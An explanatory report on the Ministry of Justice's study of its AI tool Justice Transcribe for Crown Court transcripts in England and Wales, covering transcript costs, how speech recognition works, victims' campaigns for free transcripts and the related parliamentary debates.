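# AI court transcripts in England and Wales: the Ministry of Justice's trial of Justice Transcribe

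## How a Crown Court hearing becomes a transcript, and what it costs

On 14 April 2026 the UK Ministry of Justice (MoJ) announced a study of whether its in-house AI tool, Justice Transcribe, can transcribe Crown Court hearings in England and Wales accurately enough to make transcripts cheaper and quicker to obtain. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the MoJ agency that runs the courts, leads the study. The MoJ said in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* that the findings could significantly reduce transcript fees, which have run to hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds.

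The Crown Court tries serious crimes, usually with a jury. It keeps audio recordings of its hearings but does not routinely produce transcripts, which are word-for-word written records of what people said. Someone types a transcript only when a person or another court wants one, and this causes most of the cost and delay.

### The recording

Until 2012 the Crown Court used stenographers, who took down speech as it happened. They trained for four years to reach 220 words a minute, according to The Independent's *Art of court stenographer faces the final sentence*, and the last 17 worked at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Their final day was Friday 23 March 2012, according to the crime website murdermap's *Old Bailey Farewell to Stenographers* (2012). The following Monday the Old Bailey switched to DARTS, a digital system for recording and storing court audio. HMCTS had piloted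 DARTS in seven Crown Courts from October 2009, and the Old Bailey was the last of 97 sites to receive it. HMCTS expected to save £5m a year, Solicitors Journal reported in *End of stenographers prompts concerns for criminal justice*.

The stenographers' professional body objected at the time. Mary Sorene, secretary of the British Institute of Verbatim Reporters, told Solicitors Journal that the microphones picked up every stray noise, that nobody could tell who was speaking when voices overlapped, and that some witnesses spoke too quietly to register. "Once a witness is gone, they're gone," she said. Sorene was speaking for people who were losing their work, but her objections were specific, and they apply to any transcript made from a recording.

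DARTS is still in use. HMCTS rebuilt it and finished moving nearly 600 terabytes of audio to cloud storage in May 2025. HMCTS's *The DARTS challenge* (2026) describes the recordings as "the official legal record" and as the definitive account when someone appeals. Anyone with access to the audio can therefore check a transcript against it, whether a typist or a machine produced the text.

Rule 5.5 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules* (2025), published by the MoJ, requires the court officer to arrange for a recording of Crown Court proceedings where someone may appeal to the Court of Appeal, unless the court directs otherwise. The officer must arrange for a transcript only if the Registrar, the official who handles criminal appeals, or anyone else wants one. Magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious offences, never record their hearings, according to the government's page *Apply for a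 transcript of a court or tribunal hearing*. There is therefore no audio from them to transcribe, though the government plans to change that.

### Ordering a transcript

A request starts with form EX107, HMCTS's *Request for transcription of Court or Tribunal proceedings* (2025). The requester identifies the case and the judge, gives the date and approximate start and finish times, chooses the part of the hearing and the speed of delivery, and gives a reason. They also say whether they want a new transcript or a copy of an existing one, and whether they know of any reporting restriction (a ban on publishing certain details of a case). People not involved in the case can also apply. Signing the form commits the requester to pay if the transcription company produces a transcript, so it makes sense to tick the box for an estimate first.

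The form goes to the court that held the hearing. Staff there have two working days to process it, according to HMCTS's *Guidance for requesting a transcript*, last updated in October 2025. They note whether the requester has permission, whether any restrictions apply, and whether a judge must approve the finished transcript before its release.

Rule 5.5 entitles anyone who asks and pays to a transcript of a public hearing, unless supplying it would breach a reporting restriction. For a private hearing, only the Registrar and people who were in the room qualify, unless the court directs otherwise. But Robbie Moore, the Conservative MP who opened a Commons debate on the subject on 23 March 2026, said that the judge's approval alone "can add weeks, if not months", according to the record of the debate on Westminster Brief.

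The court then sends the form to a private company. Five firms do this work under an HMCTS agreement that runs until June 2027. In civil cases the requester can choose any of them, but each Crown Court has one supplier. Acolad covers London and Leeds, for example, and Marten Walsh Cherer covers Liverpool and Manchester. The company downloads the audio from DARTS, which now takes minutes instead of hours.

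The company then sends an estimated quote, because nobody has counted the words yet. eScribers says on its page *Crown Courts* that it bases the estimate on the length of the hearing, and assumes a full day if the requester gives no times. Customers without an account pay the whole estimate before typing begins. The delivery period starts only once the company has both the payment and usable audio. Standard delivery takes 12 working days, and delivery in seven days, three days, 48 hours or overnight costs more. If a judge has to approve the transcript, the company's deadline is for sending it to the court, and the requester then waits however long the judge takes. Afterwards, the company invoices for the actual number of words and refunds or charges the difference.

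Copies cost far less. eScribers charges 10p a page for a passage it has already typed for someone else. Natalie Byrom, a former HMCTS adviser on open data, notes in the *Law Gazette* that the copy rate varies between suppliers. In HMCTS's price list for civil cases, it ranges from nothing at Acolad to 45p a page at The Transcription Agency. If a second authorised request for the same passage arrives before the first is complete, the requesters split the bill equally. Otherwise, the first requester pays for all the typing and later ones pay the copy rate.

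A requester can keep the bill down by ordering only part of a trial. In roughly the order in which a jury trial produces them, the separate items in the HMCTS guidance are:

- the prosecution's opening of the facts, and the barristers' opening and closing speeches;
- the evidence of a named witness, either whole or limited to the evidence in chief (questions from the side that called the witness), the cross-examination or the re-examination;
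- legal arguments, and the judge's rulings on them;
- the judge's summing-up, which contains the directions on the law and a review of the evidence for the jury;
- proceedings after the verdict;
- the antecedents (the defendant's background and previous offences) and the mitigation, which is the defence barrister's speech about sentence;
- the sentencing remarks, in which the judge gives the sentence and the reasons for it;
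- any ruling on confiscation.

The route to verdict, the sequence of questions a judge gives a jury to guide its decision, has no entry of its own, so a requester would have to describe it under "other". People also cannot order fragments. eScribers will type a whole cross-examination but not five minutes from the middle of one.

Requesting part of a hearing also requires some knowledge of what happened, because the requester has to name the witness or the barrister and, for many items, give the times. Julia Jensen, a solicitor who represents abuse victims in compensation claims, wrote in the *Law Gazette* in 2024 that victims are often in court only to give their own evidence. A victim who was there only to testify has little way of knowing which afternoon of a three-week trial to pay for. The safe choice is the whole hearing, but it costs the most. Some victims and bereaved relatives can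 already get the sentencing remarks free.

### The price

Transcription companies charge by the folio, a block of 72 words. For civil, family and tribunal hearings, HMCTS publishes the maximum that each supplier may charge. In October 2025 the maximum for the 12-day service ranged from 83p a folio at Acolad to £1.50 at The Transcription Agency. HMCTS publishes no such list for the Crown Court, where requesters get the price from the company. eScribers, which covers much of the South East along with Bradford and Teesside, publishes its Crown Court rates online. It estimates that a minute of audio contains two and a half folios, or 180 words. The hourly prices below are therefore based on 150 folios an hour.

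| Delivery by eScribers | Per folio, before VAT | Per hour of audio, before VAT | Per hour, with 20% VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 working days | £1.09 | £163.50 | £196.20 |
| 7 working days | £1.26 | £189.00 | £226.80 |
| 3 working days | £1.36 | £204.00 | £244.80 |
| 48 hours | £1.41 | £211.50 | £253.80 |
| Overnight | £1.51 | £226.50 | £271.80 |

An older published rate makes for easier arithmetic. One supplier put its average charge at about £150 per court hour plus VAT, a figure that The Justice Gap's *Open Justice* cites and that seems to date from 2017. Take a trial of ten days with five hours of recorded proceedings a day:

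$$10 \times 5 \times £150 = £7{,}500$$

With VAT at 20 per cent, the bill is £9,000. The same 50 hours would cost £8,175 at eScribers' current standard rate, or £9,810 with VAT, so the older figure is still a fair guide.

The cost of a transcript depends heavily on how fast people talk. Acolad's page *Court Transcripts* quotes 85p a folio for civil work and an estimated £102 an hour, which implies 120 folios an hour, or 144 words a minute. If the ten-day trial went at that pace, the bill at eScribers' rate would be about £7,850 with VAT, nearly £2,000 less for the same ten days in court. Transcripts of parts of a trial cost much less. At eScribers' standard rate and its own assumed speed, 20 minutes of sentencing remarks would cost about £65 with VAT and a three-hour summing-up about £590.

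Moore told the Commons that tying each court to one company creates a monopoly and drives up prices. The published figures only weakly support this. eScribers has to compete for civil work, but its Crown Court rates for 12-day and 48-hour delivery are the same as its maximum civil rates in the October 2025 list. Its *Civil & Family Courts* page now shows slightly higher prices for civil hearings than it charges for the Crown Court. However, eScribers is only one of five suppliers, and the others give Crown Court prices only on request.

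It is also unclear who is responsible for the level of the fees. Daniel Francis, a Labour MP, said in the same debate that HMCTS had told him the companies set their own fees. The Justice Gap reported that the companies say they charge the rates in their MoJ contracts. Both statements could be true if the firms bid prices that the contracts then fixed. What people actually pay is even harder to establish. In January 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman (2026), told Parliament in the written answer *Law Reporting* that the MoJ holds no data on what victims have paid even for sentencing remarks.

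Most of the money pays for labour. The supplier that gave the £150 figure said that typing takes about five times as long as listening, so the 50-hour trial would take some 250 hours to type. At £150 per court hour, that is £30 for each hour of typing, which also has to cover the company's other costs and any profit. The work includes preparing a title page with the parties, the lawyers and any reporting restrictions, and redaction, the removal of names and details that the law or a judge's order forbids anyone to disclose. Redaction would still be necessary even if software typed perfectly. The justice minister Jake Richards told the March debate that it needs careful manual review, because a reader can sometimes identify a protected person by combining details that look harmless individually.

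### What speech recognition does

Speech recognition software converts recorded speech into text. It cuts the audio into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much sound each slice contains at each pitch. A neural network, trained on many hours of speech paired with the correct text, then uses these measurements to calculate the most probable sequence of words. This calculation depends heavily on context. "Counsel" and "council" sound the same, but the network picks "counsel" in a courtroom sentence because the surrounding words make it more likely. Because the network relies on likelihood, it may turn poor audio into a fluent phrase that nobody spoke, an error engineers call a hallucination.

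The text at this point is a continuous stream that does not show who is talking. In the next step, speaker attribution, the software compares the voices in the recording, groups the passages that seem to come from the same person, and labels them "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. A person or another program must then match the labels to the judge, the witness and the barristers. A separate microphone channel for each person makes this much easier. One of Sorene's complaints in 2012 was that DARTS used a single channel.

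In an optional third step, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns the text into a summary or a set of notes. According to the MoJ's Justice AI Unit, Justice Transcribe transcribes hearings as they happen and turns the result into structured case notes. Such notes may suit a judge preparing a decision, but they are no substitute for a transcript. A victim who wants to know exactly what a barrister said about her needs only the first two steps, provided they are done well.

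Court hearings are hard to transcribe well. The Ministry of Justice's *Using AI to analyse foreign language audio* (2026) lists slang, overlapping speech and bad sound among the conditions that mainstream tools are not always built to handle. The paper is about recordings in other languages, but stenographers complained of two of these three problems in 2012.

Software could reduce those five hours of typing by producing the draft. A person checking all of it against the recording would still have to listen to every hour at least once and stop to make corrections. For the ten-day trial, that would take at least 50 hours instead of 250. How much more than 50 would depend on the number of errors in the draft.

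The usual measure of those errors is the word error rate. A tester lines up the machine's text with a correct transcript, in the way that needs the fewest changes to turn one into the other, and counts the changes:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions), I the number of added words (insertions) and N the number of words people spoke. If a judge says "you must not convict unless you are sure" and the software drops the "not", the error rate for that sentence is one in eight, or 12.5 per cent.

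Losing an "er" from the same sentence would count as one error too, so the measure does not reflect how much a mistake matters. It also does not cover speaker attribution, so a transcript with every word right but half the answers under the wrong name would score zero. Even a low error rate can leave many mistakes over a trial. At 180 words a minute, 50 hours of proceedings contain 540,000 words, and a rate of 1 per cent would leave 5,400 errors, nearly two a minute. Calculating the rate requires a correct transcript for comparison, which somebody first has to make by hand from the recording.

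## The survivors' campaign for free transcripts

In January 2022 a jury convicted Juliana Terlizzi's former partner of drugging and raping her. Afterwards she could remember little of the ten-day trial. Her therapist explained that post-traumatic stress often causes memory loss and suggested she read the transcript, as Terlizzi recalled in the Liberal Democrats' *Campaign to change law after rape victim ordered to pay £7,500* (2023). She has waived her right to anonymity.

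Terlizzi asked the court for a free copy. It refused because it made exceptions only in cases such as murder and manslaughter. She had to approach Acolad, which quoted £7,459. "I just thought 'I can't afford this'," she said in BBC News' *Court transcript costs are exploitative*, published in October 2023. By then she was no longer able to work because of her mental health.

Terlizzi's MP, the Liberal Democrat Sarah Olney, has given differing accounts of how much of the trial Terlizzi saw. In November 2023 Olney described her as a victim who had been able to attend, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes Commons debates. In March 2026 Olney said that Terlizzi had stayed away because of the emotional toll (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Terlizzi has said she struggled to remember what happened "throughout the trial", which fits the first version better.

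### A trial that nobody recorded

The founder of the campaign Open Justice For All cannot get a transcript of the trial in which she gave evidence, because the magistrates' court never recorded it. She had accused a man of coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship that is a crime in itself, and the court acquitted him. In Justice Is Now's *Charlotte Meiger*, a podcast episode whose title misspells her surname, she said she began campaigning almost as soon as she left the building. The first person she asked about a transcript told her it would cost £20,000, and she learned only several emails later that there was no recording. Magistrates' courts keep written notes for as long as the defendant can appeal, but by the time she got her answer the court had destroyed them.

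When the Ministry of Justice announced the AI study, it called the woman behind Open Justice For All Charlotte Schreurs. According to Westminster Brief, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson called the woman behind the campaign Charlotte Meijer in the Commons on 30 June 2026. The names almost certainly belong to the same person, who for years gave journalists only her first name.

Transcription software cannot help Meijer, however accurate it becomes. The government plans to record all magistrates' hearings, but this will not help people whose cases are already over. The plan also depends on the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which ministers were still amending in October 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

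Meijer's campaign started as a petition and became a joint effort with Claire Waxman, then London's Victims' Commissioner. They called for free transcripts, recording in magistrates' courts, and a live video link for victims who want to follow the rest of a trial after testifying, according to Meijer's account in the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *A survivor's drive to campaign for accessible court transcripts* (2024).

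### Why victims want the record

In BBC News' *Empower victims with court transcripts*, Waxman said many victims hear only their own part of the trial partly because police and barristers advise them not to come back after giving evidence, sometimes for fear that they will disrupt the sentencing. Meijer had spoken to women who were told it "might look bad" to the jury if they testified behind a screen and then sat in the public gallery. In her own case, she would have had to share a three-seat bench with the defendant's best friend and sister if she had stayed.

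The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases, says that victims have a right to stay and that it has no policy of advising them otherwise, according to BBC News' *'I want to know what went on in my rape trial'*. If so, the advice comes from individuals, so it is hard to say how common it is.

Missing part of a trial matters most when it ends in an acquittal. *'Shock' as victim's family quoted £22k for rape trial transcript* (BBC News, January 2024) reports the case of a Gloucestershire mother, whom the BBC called Julie, who wanted to know why a jury had cleared the man accused of raping her daughter. The family had followed advice not to attend the whole trial, and she said they were quoted £22,000 for a transcript. Some victims can get free copies of sentencing remarks, but an acquittal produces none. Waxman and Meijer have therefore also asked for the summing-up,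 which the judge gives before the verdict.

Victims also say that reading the record helps them recover. A woman the BBC called Sarah received ten pages of sentencing remarks under a government pilot. She had expected to leave them in a drawer, but she rereads them when she feels overwhelmed, because her abuser had always told her that nobody would believe her. Another woman keeps hers at her bedside, according to Meijer. In both cases the attacker was convicted and the judge praised the woman. A victim might react differently to hundreds of pages of cross-examination from a trial that ended in acquittal. Meijer has acknowledged that reading a transcript could be distressing. In 2024 she urged the government to consider offering support and to research how the remarks had affected the victims who received them.

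In principle, victims have a free alternative to a transcript. Mike Freer, then a justice minister, told Olney in 2023 that victims could apply to hear the recording at a suitable location, if the judge agreed. Meijer said that when campaigners tried this, nobody they asked knew about it. She also objected that victims would have to go back to a court and listen to the defendant's voice.

Some survivors needed transcripts quickly because of a deadline for challenging sentences. Under the unduly lenient sentence scheme, anyone can ask the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, to refer certain sentences to the Court of Appeal. At the time of the March 2026 debate, they had 28 days to ask. At the standard speed, processing the request and typing the transcript would take nearly three weeks, leaving little more than a week for the quote, the payment and the judge's approval.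 The deadline is a reason to provide sentencing remarks quickly, but it gives little support to providing free transcripts of whole trials.

### Olney's campaign and the petition

Terlizzi asked Olney for help in August 2023. By November Olney had tabled an amendment to the Victims and Prisoners Bill that would have let victims request free transcripts, and had published an open letter with 40 co-signatories, including MPs from six parties. Freer told her in the Commons on 16 November that free transcripts in all cases would be expensive and might take money from other services for victims. He added that speech-to-text software had not been accurate enough for criminal trials in the latest pilots.

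In April 2024 Olney raised the case at Prime Minister's Questions while Terlizzi watched from the gallery. Later that month the House of Lords rejected a narrower amendment, covering only the summing-up and sentencing remarks, by 211 votes to 82. Labour abstained, according to the Liberal Democrats' *Campaigners 'devastated' as Conservative Lords block proposal to give victims access* (2024). Now in government, Labour has agreed to give all victims in Crown Court cases free transcripts of sentencing remarks from spring 2027, but Olney still wants the whole transcript to be free.

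Daniel ShenSmith's petition 756036 goes further than either campaign by calling for free transcripts of every court and tribunal hearing, for everybody. He argues that the fees can stop people in small civil claims from appealing. UK Parliament's *Make all court and tribunal transcripts available free of charge* lists 202,910 signatures. The government replied on 3 March 2026 that the proposal would create "significant financial and operational pressure" while it was introducing free sentencing remarks.

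When MPs debated the petition on 23 March, Robbie Moore asked whether they regarded court records as a public good. He argued that the public would need better access to court records if the government went ahead with plans for more trials without juries, and that local newspapers can no longer keep a reporter in court. He also said that Fiona Goddard, a survivor of a Bradford grooming gang, had discovered that her case involved more than 100 witness statements she knew nothing about. A transcript would only partly solve that problem, because it includes only the statements read aloud in court.

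Steve Barclay, a Conservative former minister, pressed the government on whether the obstacle was legislation, the contracts or the technology. He suggested releasing some audio or documents first instead of waiting for a complete solution. Jake Richards, replying for the government, was cautious about releasing recordings and about AI. Others were more hopeful, including Andy Slaughter, the Labour chair of the Justice Committee, who said AI might "for once" be the solution people always present it as.

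The campaigners agree with Slaughter. When the MoJ announced its study three weeks later, Meijer welcomed it, and Waxman, now the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, called it a campaign win. Meijer had said on the podcast that a person would still need to check the text. She also said that many judges dislike the free sentencing remarks because they have to approve each transcript before its release, and that her request for summings-up had met the same objection. Faster transcription would not remove the need for approval, and judges would have more transcripts to approve if cheaper transcripts led more people to ask for them.

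### Who else the fees shut out

Bereaved relatives face the same prices. Terry Louch's nephew, Jay Sewell, was murdered in December 2018. Louch found much of the Old Bailey trial hard to hear or follow, and asked for the transcripts. His MP, Daniel Francis, told the March debate that the fee was £22,000, or £500 a day. HMCTS suggested that Louch buy only a section. He replied that he could not tell which days he needed, and years later he still has no transcript.

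People who say they are innocent may need a transcript to find grounds for an appeal. The Justice Gap reported in 2017 that one prisoner said he had paid £11,000 for his. A client of APPEAL, a charity that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, was quoted £19,000 for a three-week trial. Delay can also be a problem, because the courts' retention policy requires them to destroy transcripts after five years. Some audio is kept much longer, since the pilot that helped Sarah accepted requests about hearings as far back as March 2012.

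The cost of transcripts is also a problem outside criminal cases. In June 2026 an MP told the Commons about a victim of domestic violence who faced a bill of thousands of pounds for family court transcripts needed for an appeal. Researchers and journalists have trouble paying too. *Release the Transcripts*, a GoFundMe campaign, set an initial target of £15,000 to buy the records of child-protection cases, which it said typically cost £2 to £4 a page.

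The largest quote on record went to Sir David Davis, a Conservative MP campaigning to overturn the nurse Lucy Letby's conviction for murdering babies. He said Manchester Crown Court first told him a transcript would cost £100,000, then lowered the figure to £9,000 when he pressed. He gave no reason for the drop, but the lower quote could have been for only part of the trial, or for a copy.

### How typical the quoted prices are

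The figure that campaigners and journalists cite most often is "up to £22,000". Natalie Byrom attributes it to a BBC investigation in 2024, but Olney was already using it in November 2023. It is not the maximum, since the BBC's article about Julie also described a woman from Berkshire, "Violet", who was quoted more than £30,000. Waxman later told the BBC of a woman with a £30,000 quote, who may be the same person. Moore spoke of quotes of up to £50,000 without saying who had received them.

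At the supplier's average of £150 per court hour, a five-hour day costs £900 with VAT, which gives a rough check on these sums.

| Case | Reported by | Quote | Length of trial | Expected cost at £900 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terlizzi | BBC News | £7,459 | 10 days | £9,000 |
| APPEAL's client | The Justice Gap | £19,000 | 3 weeks | £13,500 |
| Louch | Parallel Parliament | £22,000 | 44 days, at £500 a day | £39,600 |
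| Violet | BBC News | over £30,000 | 5 weeks | £22,500 |

Terlizzi's quote was therefore slightly low for a trial of that length, and Louch's was very low. The quote for APPEAL's client was about 40 per cent higher than expected. Moore told MPs that Violet's trial had lasted seven weeks, which would make the expected cost £31,500 and may explain why her quote also looks high. Even £100,000 is not absurd for Letby's trial, which ran for about ten months, because it would pay for 111 days in court.

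A transcript of a complete trial lasting one to two weeks ordinarily costs £6,000 to £9,000, and the five-figure quotes mostly reflect long trials. The MoJ told the BBC in 2023 that victims' requests for complete trials were "incredibly rare" and that most people wanted the sentencing remarks, which typically cost about £40. Waxman put the range for sentencing remarks at £30 to £300. Acolad quoted almost £300 to a woman whose former partner had tried to kill her. She was homeless and not working, and got her copy free only because someone else had already paid for the typing.

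The MoJ gave no figure to support "incredibly rare", and the price must be part of the reason for the rarity. Terlizzi, Louch and Julie all wanted the full record and went without it. The current number of orders doesn't show how many people would ask for the transcript of a whole trial if it cost £500.

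## What the law gives victims, and the wider right Parliament rejected

Victims of sexual offences and families bereaved by homicide can already get the judge's sentencing remarks free. According to Westminster Brief, the courts minister Sarah Sackman told MPs on 30 June 2026 that the government will extend this to every victim in a Crown Court case from spring 2027. The law does not entitle victims to a free transcript of any other part of a trial. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to extend the entitlement to bail decisions and the route to verdict, and to put sentencing remarks online for anyone who asked. The Commons overturned both votes.

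### The right to sentencing remarks

Free transcripts of sentencing remarks for victims of rape and other serious sexual offences began as a pilot under the last Conservative government. In May 2025 the Independent Sentencing Review recommended keeping them, as the Labour MP Valerie Vaz (2026) noted. Bereaved families may have had free transcripts for longer, because the court that refused Juliana Terlizzi's request already made exceptions for murder and manslaughter.

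Section 22 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* extends the right to all victims in Crown Court cases. A victim applies to the Secretary of State, who must supply the transcript free and by a deadline. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations, including the deadline, the definition of "victim" and any exceptions. Ministers must consult the Lord Chief Justice before making the regulations, and both Houses must approve them. The section is in force only for limited purposes, and victims cannot use it yet.

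Ministers have given several assurances, none of which is in the Act. According to Westminster Brief, Jake Richards told MPs on 20 January 2026 that the deadline would be 14 days, and gave national security and public safety as possible grounds for rare exceptions. The next day, the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, told peers that a transcript might also have to omit details that would identify another victim, and that the government had no intention of excluding victims who cannot apply for themselves, Westminster Brief reports.

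The 14-day promise will be hard to keep under the present contracts, because standard delivery takes 12 working days, which is more than two weeks. If the government means calendar days, it will have to buy a faster service. eScribers charges about 16 per cent more for delivery in seven working days.

The Act covers only what a Crown Court judge says when sentencing an offender, so it gives victims nothing after an acquittal or a magistrates' court sentence.

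Between January and April 2026, members of both Houses proposed five other rights to free transcripts, each with a deadline of 14 days from the request. None has become law.

| Proposal | Free transcript of | Who could get it | What happened in the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords Amendment 7, Sentencing Bill | Crown Court sentencing remarks | Anyone | MPs rejected it by 319 to 127 on 20 January |
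| Lords Amendment 1, Victims and Courts Bill | Route to verdict and bail decisions | Victims | MPs rejected it by 291 to 158 on 25 March |
| Lords Amendment 3, Victims and Courts Bill | Crown Court sentencing remarks, online | Anyone | MPs rejected it by 286 to 163 on 25 March |
| Amendment 17, Courts and Tribunals Bill | Magistrates' court hearings | Victims | A committee rejected it by 8 to 5 on 23 April |
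| New Clause 12, Courts and Tribunals Bill | Summing-up and bail decisions | Victims | Its sponsor withdrew it on 28 April |

### How a right for anyone became a right for victims

The new right began as a broader Conservative amendment. Lords Amendment 7 would have let anyone request the sentencing remarks in a Crown Court case. According to the text in UK Parliament's *Sentencing Bill*, a judge would first have had to approve their release, after considering the accuracy of the record and any reporting restrictions.

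Richards objected that a legal duty on judges to approve every transcript would add to their work while they were trying to reduce the case backlog. He also said that if anyone could ask for free transcripts of remarks, court staff might "spend all their time issuing transcripts". Judges already approve many transcripts before release, so his objection was mainly to the number of transcripts. The government's replacement reduced that number by giving the right only to victims.

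The replacement also left out the requirement for the judge's approval, but the Act allows the Criminal Procedure Rules to restore it. If they do, the 14 days will have to cover the judge's reading time as well as the typing.

The Liberal Democrats welcomed the new clause. Their justice spokesperson, Jess Brown-Fuller, asked whether the government would work with them on AI transcription, which the Lady Chief Justice had praised after a pilot in the asylum tribunals. In the Lords, the Conservative justice spokesman, Lord Keen of Elie, accepted the compromise but said his party would raise publication again in the Victims and Courts Bill.

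### The route to verdict and bail decisions

In February 2026 Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed free transcripts of summings-up and bail decisions. She then replaced the summing-up with the route to verdict, a list of questions for the jury. She explained that a minister had raised practical concerns about summings-up, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Keen of Elie debates involving the Ministry of Justice* (2026). The Victims' Commissioner's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) reports that Waxman supported the new version. Peers passed it on 10 March by 273 votes to 180, as UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records.

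The amendment was much narrower than some of the publicity suggested. PoliticsHome's *Labour MPs Told To Block Amendments* (2026) reported that the amendment would give victims free transcripts of "court proceedings", and mentioned charges of tens of thousands of pounds. Nick Timothy, the shadow justice secretary, told MPs it was unacceptable to charge victims as much as £7,000. But the price Terlizzi was quoted was for the whole trial, and under the amendment she would still have had to pay for nearly all of it.

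The Commons' only official reason for rejecting Brinton's amendment was that it would put "undue pressure on the resources" of HMCTS and the Judicial Office, which supports the judges, according to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*. The Commons used the same words to reject Keen's plan to publish sentencing remarks.

In the debate on 25 March, the victims minister, Alex Davies-Jones, argued mainly that the documents would be of little use. According to Westminster Brief, she said that a route to verdict is typically very short and is sometimes not written down. Juries do not reveal their answers to the questions or give reasons, so a victim would learn nothing more about why the jury reached its verdict.

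This fits poorly with the official reason, because a very short document should be cheap to supply. Where a written version exists, staff would mainly have to find it, check it for restricted details and send it. Where the judge only spoke the questions, a typist could take them from the recording. If the questions took up five minutes of audio, typing them would cost about £16 with VAT at eScribers' standard rate. The total could be large across thousands of cases, but the Commons reason contains no estimate.

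Davies-Jones was right that the questions cannot explain a verdict, but they could still help a complainant after an acquittal. In a rape trial, the jury may have to decide whether the woman consented and, separately, whether the man reasonably believed that she did. She would not learn which question had decided the case, but she would see that a jury can acquit without concluding that she lied.

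The government had a better case on bail. The victims' code, which sets out the service victims should receive, already entitles them to be told the outcome and any conditions within five working days. Officials do not always keep to the code, but a transcript 14 days after a request would be a poor substitute for a prompt phone call. The amendment also posed a practical problem because it covered bail decisions in every criminal court, and magistrates make many of them in hearings that nobody records.

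MPs comfortably rejected Brinton's amendment, as TheyWorkForYou's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) shows. They rejected Keen's by a majority of 123 according to Beyond the Vote's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), or 122 by TheyWorkForYou's count. Several MPs, including one from Labour, asked why a minister who said she wanted to "go further" was voting against the amendments. Davies-Jones replied that the government would see what more it could do when the Bill returned to the Lords.

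### The AI study and Brinton's decision

The Bill returned to the Lords on 15 April, the day after the MoJ announced its AI study. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords, told peers that victims still needed better access to information, particularly in cases without a conviction. She presented the study as the next step, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reasons* (2026).

Brinton could have asked the Lords to insist on her amendment, which would have sent it back to the Commons, but she chose not to. She thanked Levitt for the study, said her party understood the pressure that more transcripts would put on the courts at current prices, and mentioned that Liberal Democrat MPs had already tabled an amendment to another Bill. She said she was grateful for the progress and "that is why I did not retable my original amendment today". Peers then accepted the Commons' decision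 without a vote.

The study therefore helped persuade her. The government had been discussing transcripts with her for weeks, and Levitt said the two of them had spent "significant time" on the amendments. In January, the Liberal Democrats had also asked for work on AI transcription. The MoJ may have planned the study anyway, but announcing it the day before the debate gave Levitt something to offer.

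In return, Brinton gave up a chance to bargain. The Commons could have rejected her amendment again, but the government wanted to finish the Bill, which became law two weeks later. The study came with no promise of anything more for victims, whatever its findings. Brinton said her party would watch for the results and hold ministers to account.

Ministers later cited the study when they opposed other proposals. Sackman did so on 23 April, when a committee considered magistrates' courts, and on 28 April, when the issue was summings-up. In June she told MPs she hoped technology would lower costs and make transcripts "freely available to all in due course", but she gave no date.

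### Keen's case for publishing sentencing remarks

Keen asked the Lords to insist on his amendment. He argued that victims, journalists and the public should be able to read a judge's reasons, and mentioned the new inquiry into grooming gangs. He also said that public confidence would depend more on those reasons now that the Sentencing Act had created a presumption against short prison sentences.

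Brinton replied that his plan would make victims "the afterthought". Officials would have to notify a victim quickly, which she said they already fail to do in other situations, and the victim would then have to formally request anonymity. Levitt added that a victim could ask for anonymity but could not stop publication. She doubted that 14 days would be enough for the police or prosecutors to find every victim, explain the choice and wait for an answer, and for someone then to redact a long document.

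The wording of the amendment supports their concerns. It required the court to prevent readers from identifying a victim only if the victim asked, and it did not mention witnesses. Victims of sexual offences already have a right to anonymity, but victims of stalking or burglary would have depended on receiving the notice and answering it in time. The January amendment had required a judge to consider reporting restrictions before release. Keen's new version gave victims less protection by dropping this requirement, perhaps because the government had objected to the extra work for judges.

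His general argument is harder to dismiss, because judges deliver sentencing remarks in open court. Some remarks in cases of public interest are already online, and broadcasters can film them if the judge agrees, as Sackman told the committee on 23 April. Kieran Mullan, a Conservative justice spokesman, asked the same committee why a transcript needed redaction when anyone could sit in court and write down every word.

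Brown-Fuller answered that mentioning the corner shop at the end of a victim's road could give away her address, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 2* (2026). Few people in the public gallery would remember the shop, but an online transcript would let anyone look it up years later.

A plan with automatic anonymity and a longer deadline would have dealt with most of Brinton's objections. It would also have cost more, because staff would have had to anonymise every transcript instead of only those where a victim asked. Davies-Jones had told MPs in March that AI tools could not yet reliably anonymise the complex and sensitive material in criminal cases. Cheaper typing alone would therefore not make Keen's plan affordable.

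Keen lost the April vote by 209 to 260. UK Parliament records show that all 56 Liberal Democrats who took part voted against him. By his count, 55 Liberal Democrats had supported his amendment on 10 March, when the Lords first passed it by 252 votes to 171. If the 56 had voted with him in April, he would have won by 265 to 204.

Keen said he did not know the reason for "a little wobble" among the Liberal Democrats. Brinton said they had been very concerned about victims' safety at the earlier stage, which is hard to reconcile with their votes. In the meantime the government had negotiated with Brinton, while Levitt complained that she could not get a meeting with the Conservatives. The fears about anonymity were well founded, but the talks probably also influenced the Liberal Democrats' decision to change sides.

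### Whether victims would benefit from a summing-up

Brown-Fuller revived Brinton's original idea on 28 April with New Clause 12 to the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which would have given victims free transcripts of summings-up and bail decisions. Mullan supported her. He assumed that judges write such remarks down beforehand, and said it would not be much to ask any who do not to start doing so. Staff could then quickly check a transcript against the judge's text (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 12*, 2026).

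Sackman spoke after him but did not respond to this suggestion. She said someone must review each summing-up by hand for accuracy, which takes resources. She also doubted that many victims would gain much from one. The judge gives the summing-up before the jury deliberates, so it cannot reflect the jury's decision, and it might confuse people without the rest of the trial.

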